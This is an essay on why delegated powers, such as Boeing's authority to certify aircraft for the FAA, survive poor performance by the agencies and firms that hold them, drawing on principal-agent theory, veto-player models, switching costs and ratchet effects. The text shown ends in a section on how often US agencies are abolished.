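# Why delegated oversight and purchasing powers outlast poor performance, and what that implies for AI safety bodies

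## Delegated authority and the ways it can end

Governments hand much of their inspecting, certifying and buying to agencies and private companies, along with the legal power to make the decisions involved. They usually keep the right to take that power back. In 2019, after two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped the company from issuing the certificates that declare each new aircraft of that type safe to fly. The FAA did the work itself for years, and in July 2026 it announced the full return of that power to Boeing (FAA, 2026).

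Delegated authority is the power to decide, inspect, certify or buy on someone else's behalf. Political scientists describe such arrangements with two terms from economics. A principal is the person or body that grants the power and could legally take it back, such as a legislature, a president or a regulator. An agent is the agency, firm or other body that uses it. One organisation can be both. The FAA, for example, is Congress's agent and Boeing's principal. An agent can also have several principals who disagree. Open Casebook's *Who Controls Agency Discretion?*, a teaching text on US administrative law, raises the possibility that agencies play Congress and the president off against each other and so escape real oversight by either.

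Oversight powers let an agent inspect a factory, certify a product or license a firm. Purchasing powers let it choose suppliers, approve other bodies' contracts or skip reviews that ordinary purchases must pass. An agent's purchases are easier to judge than its inspections, because a bad purchase usually leaves an invoice, a delivery date and a machine that does not do what the contract promised. A bad inspection may leave no trace for years.

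*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines delegation as a formal decision in public law that transfers policy-making authority from elected politicians, or the offices they manage directly, to a public or private body outside their direct management. The conflict of interest is easy to see when that body is private. The FAA describes Boeing's certifying unit as an independent group within the company that represents the FAA, but its members work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they certify. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of certificates* gives the regulator some protection. It allows the head of the FAA to reconsider a private delegate's action at any time, and requires them to change or reverse it if they find it unreasonable or unwarranted.

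The interests of public agents are harder to identify. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, reports only mixed evidence for the old assumption in economics that bureaucrats try to enlarge their budgets and territory, and points to agencies that declined power. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, argued before the Supreme Court that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases. An agency's own ambition may therefore not be the cause when its powers grow.

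### Why principals delegate

Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four common reasons why principals delegate: to gain expertise they lack, to save effort by setting general terms and leaving an agent to deal with particular problems as they arise, to make their promises credible, and to have someone else take the blame for unpopular decisions. A single grant of power may serve several of these purposes. The political scientist Neil Mitchell gives a similar list in *Why Delegate?*, according to a *Commissioned Book Review* of it, and adds that principals sometimes delegate because they cannot settle a disagreement among themselves.

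There is a good argument that expertise, the usual justification for delegating authority, explains less than it seems to. A minister who lacked only knowledge could hire specialists, set their goals and keep them under ordinary political control, as Paul Tucker argues in a book on central banks and regulators, reviewed in The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker thinks shielding an agency from politicians is justified because politicians have trouble keeping long-term commitments. A government that promises low inflation will be tempted to break the promise before an election, and a central bank outside its control removes the temptation. The law article *Delegating for Trust* proposes that Congress may also delegate to gain public trust for policy decisions. Agencies must follow procedures that courts can enforce, and the public may find decisions made that way more credible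 than those of a legislature it suspects of serving special interests.

Another motive for delegating, less respectable but old, is to shift blame. In LSE's *Principals, agents and passing the buck* (2021), Mitchell gives the example of Cesare Borgia, who in 1502 left the cruelty of his rule to a Spanish minister and then held him accountable for it. The minister's execution apparently pleased the public. Mitchell also cites senior managers at Volkswagen, who tried to shift responsibility for the company's emissions scandal onto their subordinates.

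Why a principal delegates power affects how easily it can take that power back. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect principals who want to bind themselves to give the agent more power and to keep weaker controls over it afterwards. The power is then hard to take back by design, which protects a central bank that performs badly as well as one that performs well. A principal that mainly wanted expertise has less reason to bind itself, although it may still find that nobody else has the expertise.

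### What counts as underperformance

Underperformance means results that fall short of the delegation's stated purpose, as shown by an audit, an inquiry, an accident or missed targets. The definition specifies the stated purpose because principals often have unstated ones too, and an agent can fail at its official task while still serving its principal well by drawing blame away from the principal.

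Underperformance is hard to prove, especially in oversight, because an inspectorate's successes are accidents that did not happen, and nobody can count those directly. In a standard model that Gersen describes, the outcome depends on both the agent's action and a random element the agent does not control. A principal who observes only the outcome therefore cannot tell good work from good luck. A rule requiring seat belts may be sound policy and still disappoint, for example because drivers who feel safer drive more aggressively.

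Suppose that a careful inspectorate has a 1% chance each year of letting through a defect that causes a fatal accident, and a careless one has a 3% chance. The careful inspectorate will get through five years without an accident about 95% of the time, and the careless one about 86% of the time. A principal who initially thought the two equally likely would be only about 53% sure of having the careful one after five years without an accident. An accident in the first year would be stronger evidence, raising the probability of carelessness from 50% to 75%, but a principal who then punished the inspectorate would still have a 25% chance of punishing a careful one.

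Putting more pressure on the agent does not necessarily help. *Over-Accountability* (Gersen and Stephenson, 2023) examines situations in which a fully rational but poorly informed principal rewards bad actions over good ones, so that effective accountability makes the agent less likely to act in the principal's interests. If a ministry judged an inspectorate by the number of defects it reported, for example, the inspectorate would have reason to look for many small faults and neglect to look for a single serious one.

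Principals can improve their information by deciding in advance what good performance would look like. A 2018 US law required the FAA to set performance measures for aircraft certification and apply them to both itself and industry, and the FAA (2019) told Congress that it had settled on 14. A principal that can still do the work itself can also compare the agent's results with its own. The FAA did this before July 2026, while it and Boeing were issuing certificates in alternating weeks, and the two recorded comparable findings on production quality. Such a comparison covers only what both parties look for and will not reveal a defect that both miss.

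An agent may also lose support without failing at anything. *Reversing delegation?* (Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni, 2022) examines courts, central banks, regulators and international bodies whose legitimacy politicians had challenged in public. Governments questioned the position of energy regulators in Britain and Italy, which had often failed to bring prices down through competition. But international human rights courts drew attacks because they heard more cases and extended their reach into matters that governments considered their own.

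The two conditions can occur together, since a hostile principal can make an agent fail. Under President Trump, the United States refused to appoint new members to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, and so blocked its work. Anyone who measured its output after that would have recorded a failure, but one of its own principals had caused it.

Thatcher and colleagues found that politicians rarely took powers back for long and frequently added to them. But they chose to study bodies that had made contested decisions, and they call a body effective if it decides important matters and others treat its decisions as binding. A body could meet that test and still make the wrong decisions. Their finding is good evidence that unpopular bodies tend to survive, but weaker evidence that incompetent ones do.

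### Six outcomes

When a principal is dissatisfied with an agent, one of six things can happen to each power it has delegated. These outcomes apply to individual powers rather than to whole agencies, because an agency may lose one power in the same year that it gains another.

| Outcome | What happens to the power | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The agent goes on using it on the same terms | Several European governments challenged the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, but did not try to cut its powers | Thatcher and colleagues |
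| Enlarged | The principal extends it or loosens the controls on it | Many Latin American governments made their central banks more independent | Thatcher and colleagues |
| Narrowed | The agent keeps it for fewer matters or under tighter controls | In 2020 Congress barred the FAA from delegating certain findings on critical design features until it had validated the assumptions about human factors behind them | U.S. Code |
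| Suspended and restored | The principal withdraws it and later gives it back | Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX | FAA |
| Moved to another body | A different agent takes it over | Governments in Europe's five largest countries merged some regulators into new agencies | Thatcher and colleagues |
| Ended | The principal takes it back or lets it lapse, and no other agent receives it | Some European governments returned certain powers, especially over prices, from regulators to ministries | Thatcher and colleagues |

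Only the last of these is a reversal, meaning the withdrawal of a power in law and in practice. Thatcher and colleagues use a wider term, "de-delegation", for any formal change that reduces an agent's powers or strengthens the controls over it, so it covers much of what the table lists as narrowing. They found little lasting change even under this broad definition, which suggests that full reversals are rarer still, at least among the bodies they studied.

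Narrowing is easy to overlook because a principal can do it without changing the original grant of authority. Thatcher and Stone Sweet describe an agent's freedom as a "zone of discretion", meaning the powers it holds minus the controls its principal can use to shape or annul its decisions. Adding a review stage therefore shrinks the zone, just as removing a power does.

Whether a withdrawal of authority looks permanent also depends on when one observes it. In 2024, an observer could reasonably have concluded that Boeing's authority to issue 737 MAX certificates had ended, because the FAA had withdrawn it five years earlier and had not yet returned it. The European regulators call for the same caution, since Thatcher and colleagues report that governments often reversed their own withdrawals over time.

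Abolishing an organisation doesn't necessarily end its powers, and an organisation can also lose powers while it continues to exist. None of the five European governments abolished a regulator outright. When they merged regulators, the old organisation disappeared, but its successor usually had more extensive powers. Boeing's certification unit, by contrast, survived but lost one of its powers. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the company's general authorisation to carry out certification work for another three years, at a time when Boeing still could not issue the final certificates for the 737 MAX or the 787. Gersen corrects the common belief that agencies last forever, writing that they are "often terminated or restructured", but a restructured agency may keep all its powers under a new name.

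A body can also keep its formal powers but lose the ability to use them, as the Appellate Body did. Thatcher and colleagues call this "de facto de-delegation", a term they also apply to budget cuts and refusals to comply with an agent's decisions. The Appellate Body's case is closer to a suspension than a reversal, because a later government could revive the body by making appointments, without changing the rules that created it.

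### Statutory and administrative footing

How hard a power is to withdraw depends partly on where it comes from. A power has a statutory footing if it comes from legislation and only legislation can remove it. It has an administrative footing if it comes from an executive order, a memo or an agreement that someone can change without legislation.

US aircraft certification involves both statutory and administrative delegation. Congress gave the FAA its power to issue airworthiness certificates by statute, and only another act of Congress can take it away. The same statute lets the head of the FAA delegate the work to a qualified private person and rescind the delegation "at any time for any reason" he or she considers appropriate. Boeing's power is therefore administrative, even though a statute permits it, so the FAA could withdraw it in 2019 and return it in 2026 without asking Congress.

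European Union legislation, which takes precedence over national statutes, requires member states to have independent regulators in certain sectors. Thatcher and colleagues found that these rules, along with interventions by the European Commission, had restricted or reversed national attempts to take powers back. In several cases the European rules came after the national government had created the regulator, so a power that was fairly easy to withdraw at first became harder to withdraw.

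The law determines who may withdraw a delegated power, but who can take over the work depends on fallback capacity, the staff, skill and money with which someone else could do it. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate panel that the agency would need 10,000 more employees and an extra $1.8 billion a year to do everything that manufacturers' designated employees then did for it (AP, *FAA Defends Its Reliance on Aircraft Makers to Certify Jets*, 2019). Elwell was defending delegation, so the figures are an interested party's estimate. It is still plausible that the FAA would have needed more staff and money, because its dependence had built up over a long period. In *Statement of Daniel K. Elwell*, he traced delegation in US aviation safety to the 1920s and noted that Congress had continually expanded it since creating the FAA in 1958.

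A principal's fallback capacity varies from task to task, even with the same agent. The FAA had enough inspectors to take over the final check on new 737 MAX aircraft, and later on the 787. By Elwell's figures, it had far too few people to take over the rest of the certification work, although the law allowed it to rescind that delegation just as freely.

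## Why a principal may leave a failing agent in place

A principal often leaves a power with an agent that has performed poorly, even though it has the legal right to withdraw that power. The principal may not know how poor the results are, may lack the votes to act, or may judge that a change isn't worth making. Political scientists and economists have developed theories for each of these explanations, and the theories differ on which powers they predict will last.

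### Drift and hidden information

Drift is the gap between what the principals wanted when they delegated and what the agent does. In principal-agent theory, it begins with unequal knowledge. The political scientists Roderick Kiewiet and Mathew McCubbins distinguish two forms of this inequality in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991), according to Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of student notes on the book. Hidden action means the principal cannot know everything the agent does, and hidden information means it cannot know everything the agent knows. An inspector who signs a form without visiting the factory exploits hidden action. An inspectorate that visits every factory but does not report that its test always misses a type of crack exploits hidden information. An auditor with the travel records could catch the inspector, but the principal would need its own engineers to discover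 the flaw in the test.

Kiewiet and McCubbins call the damage to the principal's interests agency loss, and the expense of limiting it agency cost. A sensible principal accepts some loss rather than spend $3 million a year on monitoring to prevent $2 million of waste. Kiewiet and McCubbins doubt that Congress can control agencies by checking on them afterwards, and put more trust in what it does beforehand, such as choosing the right people and writing their instructions well.

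Legislators can save effort by letting others do the monitoring. *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1989) describes "fire alarms", complaints from a law's intended beneficiaries that politicians use to decide when to investigate. Fire alarms work badly for some kinds of oversight, such as safety inspections. The inspected firms deal with a lenient inspector daily but have no reason to complain, and the passengers or patients whom the inspections protect may learn of a problem only after an accident.

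"Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control" (1987) argues that procedural requirements can partly replace monitoring. An agency that must announce a proposed rule, take comments and publish its reasons cannot easily surprise legislators with a finished decision, and the groups that supported the original law have time to object. These requirements help legislators oversee rulemaking, which happens in public, but they do much less to ensure the quality of factory inspections.

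### Three vetoes, or one order

McCubbins and colleagues argue that a legislature may be unable to correct an agency even when it sees everything the agency does. Correcting it takes a new law, and the agency has already changed the policy that a new law would replace by acting first.

Suppose a policy, such as the strictness of a safety rule, can take any value from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and each prefers a policy closer to its own ideal. They enact a law meant to deliver 5, but the agency that carries it out wants 8. The House, Senate and president are veto players, meaning that each must consent before the law can change.

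If the agency sets the policy at 7, it is four points from what the House wants and two from what the Senate wants, so both would vote for a bill restoring 5. But the president wants 7 and would veto any bill that changed it. The agency can therefore drift by two points even though everyone can see it doing so.

The agency would be unwise to move policy past 7. If it chose 8, all three veto players would prefer 7, and the president would accept anything above 6. Congress could then pass a bill at 6.1, which is worse for the agency than the 7 it could have had safely. Congress still could not restore the original 5, because the president would veto anything below 6. Any policy from 3 to 7 is safe from being overturned, because moving it in either direction would take it further from what at least one of the three wants.

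When a law settles two issues at once, an agency can also break up the majority that passed it. In an example from McCubbins and colleagues, a committee and one other legislator agree on a policy, and the agency then implements a different one. The best bill the committee can now pass needs a third legislator's vote, and it leaves the committee and its original partner worse off than their agreement did.

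These results depend on simplifications. The model omits Congress's power to override a veto, which would let the House and Senate restore 5 in the example above if two-thirds of each chamber wanted to. It also assumes a single conflict, and the paper acknowledges that more complicated patterns can arise when the same parties meet repeatedly.

McCubbins and colleagues' main historical case is US air pollution law. Courts read the 1970 Clean Air Act amendments as requiring the EPA to prevent significant deterioration of air quality, which Congress had arguably not anticipated. McCubbins and colleagues conclude that the original policy could not be restored because the House, the Senate and the president disagreed. In 1977 Congress instead changed the EPA's procedures, requiring a fuller written record and a clearer statement of the agency's intentions. Judges started the drift in this case,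 but the vetoes protected it in the same way.

Congress can act when an agency's policies have moved too far from what everyone wants. By 1979 many people saw the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, as the typical runaway agency, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Over the next two years Congress halted the commission's rulemaking on children's television and its most controversial investigations, and curbed its powers. Even this unusually strong reaction only narrowed what the FTC could do and left the agency in place.

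The agency that wants 8 might instead answer to a single principal that wants 5 and can revoke the power by order. Revoking it takes time, upsets allies and interrupts the work. If the principal considers those drawbacks as bad as 1.5 points of distance, it will tolerate any policy up to 6.5, and the agency will set 6.5. That is half a point less drift than the three veto players allowed. If the principal considered the drawbacks as bad as 2.5 points, it would tolerate 7.5, which is more drift than the veto players allowed. Granting a power by administrative order therefore makes it easier to withdraw only if the drawbacks of withdrawing it are also small.

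McCubbins and colleagues note that a president can act alone to some extent by dismissing agency heads and issuing executive orders. They therefore expect Congress to care more about an agency's structure and procedures.

An election can also remove an agency's protection even if its performance hasn't changed. If a president who wants 4 replaces the one who wants 7, all three veto players will prefer 4 or 5 to the existing policy of 7. Consistent with this, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that political turnover was one of the main reasons US agencies were abolished.

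The veto model is better at explaining why a principal keeps an agent whose failures suit somebody. If an inspectorate misses defects that the House, the Senate and the president all want it to catch, its failures suit none of them. But they may still disagree about the remedy. If the House would abolish the inspectorate and the Senate would double its size, each may prefer keeping the incompetent inspectorate to accepting the other's plan.

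Legislators who cannot agree on new laws can also have a good reason to keep an imperfect agent. Callander and Krehbiel use "drift" in a different sense, to mean that a fixed law's effects change as the world changes. A deadlocked legislature cannot keep amending the law to correct for this drift, but an agency with some discretion can adjust, and all sides may prefer its adjustments to a law that no longer works.

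### The cost of switching

Even when no veto player can block the change, a principal that replaces its agent must find and train a new one, transfer the records and accept some disruption. Suppose the present agent produces benefits worth 4 a year, a replacement would produce 6, and the change would cause a one-time loss of 5.

| Years the politician looks ahead | Keep the agent | Replace it | Better choice |
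|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 6 + 6 − 5 = 7 | Keep |
| 3 | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 6 + 6 + 6 − 5 = 13 | Replace |

Two politicians can agree about how badly an agent performs and how much better a replacement would be, but still disagree about replacing it because one looks further ahead. A minister who expects to move to another department in two years will bear the full burden of the change, while a successor will get most of the benefit.

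Replacing an agent takes longer to become worthwhile when the principal is unsure whether the agent is at fault. Suppose that, after an accident, the principal thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent is at fault and a 25% chance that it was only unlucky and a replacement would do no better. The expected gain from replacing it falls from 2 a year to 1.5, so three years of gains no longer make up for the losses from switching, though four years do. A principal may also gain by waiting for more evidence, since it cannot easily undo a dismissal. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, treat abolishing an agency as a decision that is costly and difficult to reverse.

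The cost of switching can grow while an agent is in place. When a government first delegates inspections, it may still employ people who used to do them. As they retire, new recruits learn to check paperwork instead. If this raises the cost of switching from 5 to 9, replacing the agent takes four and a half years to pay off, longer than a US presidential term. The principal then no longer has a reason to replace the agent, even though the agent has not improved, because it has lost the capacity to do the inspections itself.

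This gives the principal a reason to pay for some duplication. A small team that still does a tenth of the inspections may look wasteful in every year when nothing goes wrong, but it keeps the cost of switching low, and the agent knows that.

### Formal and real authority

A principal that has lost its expertise may keep the right to decide but have little influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes the right to decide (formal authority) from effective control over decisions (real authority). Real authority usually belongs to whoever has the relevant information.

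Suppose a regulator understands one in five of the cases that a certifying firm sends it. In the other four, it can accept the firm's recommendation or do nothing. Each recommendation has a 60% chance of being good for the public, which is worth 10 to the regulator, and a 40% chance of serving only the firm, which is worth −8. Accepting is then worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 on average, while doing nothing is worth zero. The regulator will therefore approve every recommendation it does not understand, even though it knows that two in five are bad and can overrule the firm at any time.

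A principal could study more of the cases, but Aghion and Tirole point out that an agent that expects to be overruled has less reason to gather information. A principal may even benefit from being too busy to interfere. Their argument is about delegation that works well, but it also describes how a principal can end up approving poor work. It is hard to tell from outside whether an overworked regulator has chosen to trust a good agent or can no longer recognise a bad one.

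*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) models a boss who promises a subordinate the freedom to decide. No court will enforce the promise, so the boss can still overrule the subordinate at any time. The boss keeps the promise as long as the future value of the subordinate's effort exceeds the gain from overruling a particular decision. A boss may therefore let a bad decision stand to preserve a reputation for not interfering. A regulator that wants firms to invest in their own inspection staff has a similar reason to be slow to take powers back.

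The FAA already had formal authority over issuing 737 MAX certificates, and it gained real authority by issuing them itself. It did not gain the same control over the rest of Boeing's certification work because it lacked the staff to take that work over.

### Protection against future majorities

Politicians sometimes deliberately make a power hard to withdraw because they worry less about the agency disobeying them than about it later obeying their successors. The political scientists Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle wrote about this danger in 1989, and *A Race for the Regs*, an article on federal rulemaking, calls it "coalitional drift". The majority that passed a law may lose an election, and its successor can repeal the law or, more easily, use budgets and oversight to make agencies carry it out differently.

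Insulating an agency from a future majority also weakens the present majority's control. Suppose a governing coalition wants policy set at 5 on some scale and fears a successor that wants 9. An obedient agency would set it at 5 now and at 9 if the coalition lost power. An insulated agency would follow the views of its professional staff and set it at 6.5 whoever won. If the coalition has a 50% chance of losing, the obedient agency's policy will be 2 points from the coalition's ideal on average and the insulated agency's 1.5, so the coalition does better with insulation. If the chance of losing is only 25%, the obedient agency's average distance falls to 1 point, and the coalition should keep control.

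In a 1989 essay, the political scientist Terry Moe described ways to insulate an agency. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, another set of student notes, he lists detailed legislation, a professional staff with few political appointees, limits on political oversight, a safe location within the government and a larger role for courts. The group that gets an agency created accepts these restrictions even though it would never choose them on technical grounds.

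An agency's opponents also help to design it, because its supporters usually need their votes. The opponents ask for procedures that let them delay and appeal decisions, and for structures that make the agency less effective. One of Moe's examples is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Unions, unsure of their future influence, obtained rules to force the agency to act, while businesses obtained a fragmented structure in return for compromising. Moe concluded that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective".

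If he is right, a single bargain can make an agency both weak and hard to remove. A principal would then learn little from the agency's poor results that the politicians who created it had not already expected. Its protections against interference would also block people who only wanted to improve it.

De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, argues that Moe treats political uncertainty as constant when it varies greatly. In his model, two groups compete repeatedly for power and can either destroy each other's programmes or leave them alone. When one group is likely to keep winning, only the weaker group insulates its programmes, during its rare periods in office. When both expect to win sometimes, they may cooperate by sparing each other's programmes. A government might therefore keep an agency that it dislikes and could legally abolish,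 because it hopes the opposition will do the same when in power.

How well legislation protects an agent also depends on the system of government. US laws are hard to pass and therefore hard to repeal, so protections written into them tend to last. De Figueiredo reports Moe and Michael Caldwell's argument that this does not work in a parliamentary system, where the next majority can repeal the protections. European regulators, however, found protection in European Union law, which a national majority cannot repeal on its own.

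Some evidence suggests that politicians do look ahead in this way. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009) uses US trade laws from 1890 to 1990 to test whether legislators adjust an agency's discretion to the changes in party control they expect, and reports strong support. Officials can also entrench their views without legislation. Feinstein and Nou found in *Strategic Subdelegation* that political appointees were especially willing to pass powers to like-minded civil servants in the last months before the other party took over. These studies examine how and when powers are delegated, so they do not establish that the protections later saved any agency that had failed.

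### Clients and requests for more money

An agency acquires defenders once it starts work. Suppose a lax certification scheme saves each of 20 manufacturers $4 million a year and costs each of 50 million customers $2 a year. Customers lose $100 million in total and manufacturers gain $80 million, so the scheme does more harm than good. But each manufacturer has $4 million a year at stake and can afford to send a lobbyist to every hearing, while hardly any customer will write a letter over $2.

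An agent can gain defenders after the law passes. McCubbins and colleagues point out that legislation can reverse an agency's decision, but usually only after the decision has attracted new supporters. A firm that has trained staff and bought equipment to meet one certifier's requirements has something to lose if another certifier takes over, even if it lobbied against the first. Moe also expects the group that successfully pushed for an agency's creation to keep defending it, although the group may defend the agency's mandate more firmly than its record.

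An agent's failure can become an argument for giving it a larger budget. After an accident, the principal has to decide whether the agent used its resources badly or had too few of them, and the agent usually knows more about this than anyone else. The economist William Niskanen thought that agencies exploited this advantage to obtain larger budgets. According to Miller and Moe, he assumed that an agency has an effective monopoly on information about the true costs of what it supplies. In a later model, politicians expect agencies to deceive them and set up monitoring, which reduces the deception even when it is imperfect.

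A principal can reasonably give a failing agent more money without being deceived. Suppose an inspectorate with 100 inspectors has missed a fatal defect. Hiring 20 more would cost $3 million a year and lower the annual probability of a $50 million accident by ten percentage points, for an expected saving of $5 million a year. The principal should hire them, even if the original 100 were badly managed, unless the money would do more good elsewhere, for instance at a rival inspectorate. If the principal has no fallback capacity, there is no rival, and the failing agent is the only place to spend the money.

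If a principal raises an agent's budget after accidents and cuts it after quiet years, the agent has little financial reason to prevent accidents, although its staff may have plenty of other reasons.

### The ratchet in targets

A ratchet effect is a change that is easier to make than to undo. Economists use the term for two different things, one involving performance targets and the other the growth of government.

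The version of the ratchet effect that concerns targets comes from studies of Soviet planning. Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that planners raised a factory's target for later years if it met or exceeded its current one, which gave the manager less reason to make an effort now. Martin Weitzman set out the theory in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980).

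Suppose a factory has a target of 100 tonnes a year and could make 120. The manager receives a bonus of 1 for every tonne above the target, but counts the effort of making each tonne above 100 as a loss of 0.5. Making 120 tonnes in the first year brings a bonus of 20 and takes effort worth 10, for a net gain of 10. The planners then raise the target to 120. In the second year the manager must make the same effort just to meet the target and receives no bonus, a loss of 10 that cancels the first year's gain. After a third year like the second, the manager is 10 worse off than if the factory had stayed at 100 tonnes, so a manager who expects to be there for three years will hold back.

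The planners' difficulty is that they know less than the firm about what it could produce, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole explain. If they had known that the factory could make 120 tonnes, they could have asked for that much at the start. An inspectorate can be in the same position as the factory. If a ministry responds to 1,200 inspections this year by demanding the same number next year on a smaller budget, the inspectorate will learn to report 1,000.

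This ratchet explains why an agent might perform below its ability. It does not directly explain why the agent keeps its power, but it makes dismissal less useful, because a replacement with the same kind of target would also learn to hold back. A principal could do better by fixing the target for several years and sticking to it.

Competition may also discourage agents from holding back. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran experiments in which firms could respond to high output by raising requirements or cutting pay. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but this almost disappeared when there was. The competition gave people other places to go, which an inspectorate under a single ministry does not have.

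Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell deliberate restraint from real limits. *The Ratchet Effect*, an article based on annual surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, shows that the tests in earlier research could detect a ratchet where none existed. It proposes measuring whether good past performance makes managers see their new targets as more difficult. Target-setting is therefore a plausible reason for an agency's disappointing results, but each case needs separate evidence.

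### The ratchet in government powers

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the term "ratchet" its other meaning in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In his theory, governments acquire new powers in a crisis and give up only some of them afterwards. The ratchet is the difference between the powers a government has after the crisis and those it would have had without one. If a government has 100 powers before a war, 160 during it and 120 after it, but would have reached 105 in peacetime, the ratchet accounts for 15 of the extra powers and ordinary growth for 5.

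Much of the evidence for his theory consists of spending figures. In an article on the growth of government for Econlib, an online economics library, Higgs reports that British government spending rose from 12.7% of gross domestic product in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, after the First World War had ended, and to 30.0% in 1937. The US share rose from 7.5% to 12.1% and then 19.7% over the same years. James Q. Wilson's essay *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* describes a similar pattern in US administration, where the number of agencies and employees grew slowly at first, then explosively during the two world wars and the Depression.

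Higgs acknowledges that spending is an imperfect measure of power. The Social Security Act of 1935 gave the US government new powers at once, but had a large effect on federal spending only two decades later. He also cites particular powers that lasted, such as New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War. Purchasing rules can also last. The US government began using its contracts to promote social and economic aims during the New Deal and the war, and continued for decades after both had ended.

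Higgs thinks people's beliefs change along with the institutions. Many Americans who had opposed "big government" in 1930 came to accept it after fifteen years of depression and war. An emergency power might therefore survive even if the agency using it performed badly, because people would no longer argue about whether the programme should exist, only about how to run it.

Some of his own figures also don't fit the theory. Japan's government spent 25.4% of national output in 1937 and only 17.5% in 1960, despite the war in between. Sweden stayed neutral in both world wars, and its share hardly changed between 1913 and 1920, as Higgs would expect. But it then rose from 31.0% in 1960 to 60.1% in 1980, the highest of the six countries he compares, without a war to explain it. In a dispute over the economist Tyler Cowen's use of the Swedish example, one participant on Econlib (2014) replied that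 Sweden had felt the effects of both wars without fighting in them. That is a fair point about Sweden, but if crises abroad count, it is hard to find a country that could disprove the theory.

The statistics also pose a problem for the theory. In US federal spending since 1800, after adjusting for war-related spending and for each year's tendency to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Great Depression clearly left a ratchet. Both occurred close to a lasting increase in spending's growth rate. A change in the long-term trend may therefore have caused what look like separate steps, and the theory would then have to explain the trend.

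In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs replies that the most important legacies of emergencies are institutional and ideological, and that no statistical series can capture them. He cites, for example, a generation of well-connected officials who shaped US foreign policy for decades after the Second World War. This makes his theory more realistic but harder to test. The best evidence for it would be a list of specific emergency powers and the date each one ended. The theory still has supporters, including Novak, whose *Endogenous Ratcheting* (2025) applies it to the present era of crises.

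### Evidence against each explanation

Several of these explanations can fit the same surviving agency, so it helps to decide in advance what would count against each of them.

| Explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Hidden action and hidden information | Principals keep agents just as often after an inquiry has established what went wrong |
| Veto players | After similar failures, powers that one official can cheaply revoke last as long as powers that only legislation can remove |
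| Switching costs | Principals keep failing agents just as often when a capable replacement is ready |
| Real authority | Regulators with many experts of their own overrule agents no more often than regulators with few |
| Insulation | Politicians who expect to stay in office protect their agencies as heavily as those who expect to lose |
| Client groups | Powers with no organised beneficiaries last as long as powers with many |
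| Failure as a reason for more resources | Budgets do not rise after failures, or rise just as much after good years |
| The ratchet in targets | Agents hold back just as much when the principal has fixed their targets for years ahead |
| The ratchet in powers | Emergency powers end on schedule, or similar powers grow as fast in countries without a crisis |

Elections can help show why a failing agent keeps its powers, because they can change the veto players while leaving the agent, its clients and the cost of replacing it largely unchanged. If a new president ends a power soon after taking office, and the agent's results have not changed, vetoes were probably protecting that power. If the power survives after everyone who could have blocked its removal has gone, switching costs or a lack of expertise become more likely explanations.

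Counting reversals can mislead, however, because agents adjust to the threat of one. The agency with a single principal in the earlier example stopped at 6.5 because it would have lost its power by going further. The principal never had to revoke anything, but if it had lacked the right to do so, the agency would have set the policy at 8. De Figueiredo cites a group of scholars who make this point about Congress, which seldom punishes agencies and may seldom need to. A principal that has never withdrawn a power may therefore be unable to control its agent, or the agent may already be responding to the threat.

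## How often public bodies are abolished

Political scientists who study how delegation ends have mostly counted organisations that disappeared, because official directories list organisations rather than powers. Their figures imply that a US federal agency's annual risk of ending is between about 0.3% and nearly 4%, depending on which agencies they counted and how they defined an agency's end.

### Two counts of US agencies

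Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, compared the organisations inside US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973, and found that 27 of the earlier group had gone. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, puts that loss at about 15%. Losing 15% of a group over 50 years is equivalent to losing about 0.32% of its remaining members each year. At that rate, an agency would have a slightly better than even chance of lasting two centuries.

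Kaufman's method understated how often agencies are abolished. An office that opened in 1935 and closed in 1946 would appear in neither of his two snapshots, so he would have missed both its creation and its abolition. His 1923 group also included only organisations that had already survived until then, some of them for decades. And he left out agencies outside the executive departments, which may be more likely to be abolished.

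Lewis avoided the first two problems in his 2002 study by following each agency from its creation. He used the government's annual manual to trace every agency founded between 1946 and 1997, except advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, but 251 ÷ 426 is 59%, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work.

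Lewis's 59% cannot be converted to an annual risk by dividing it by the 51 years between 1946 and 1997, which would give 1.2%, because most of his agencies were not at risk for the whole period. An agency founded in 1990, for example, was at risk for only seven years. Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, divides a later version of the same data this way and gets 1.12%. The method works for Kaufman because all his organisations already existed in 1923 and were at risk for the whole 50 years.

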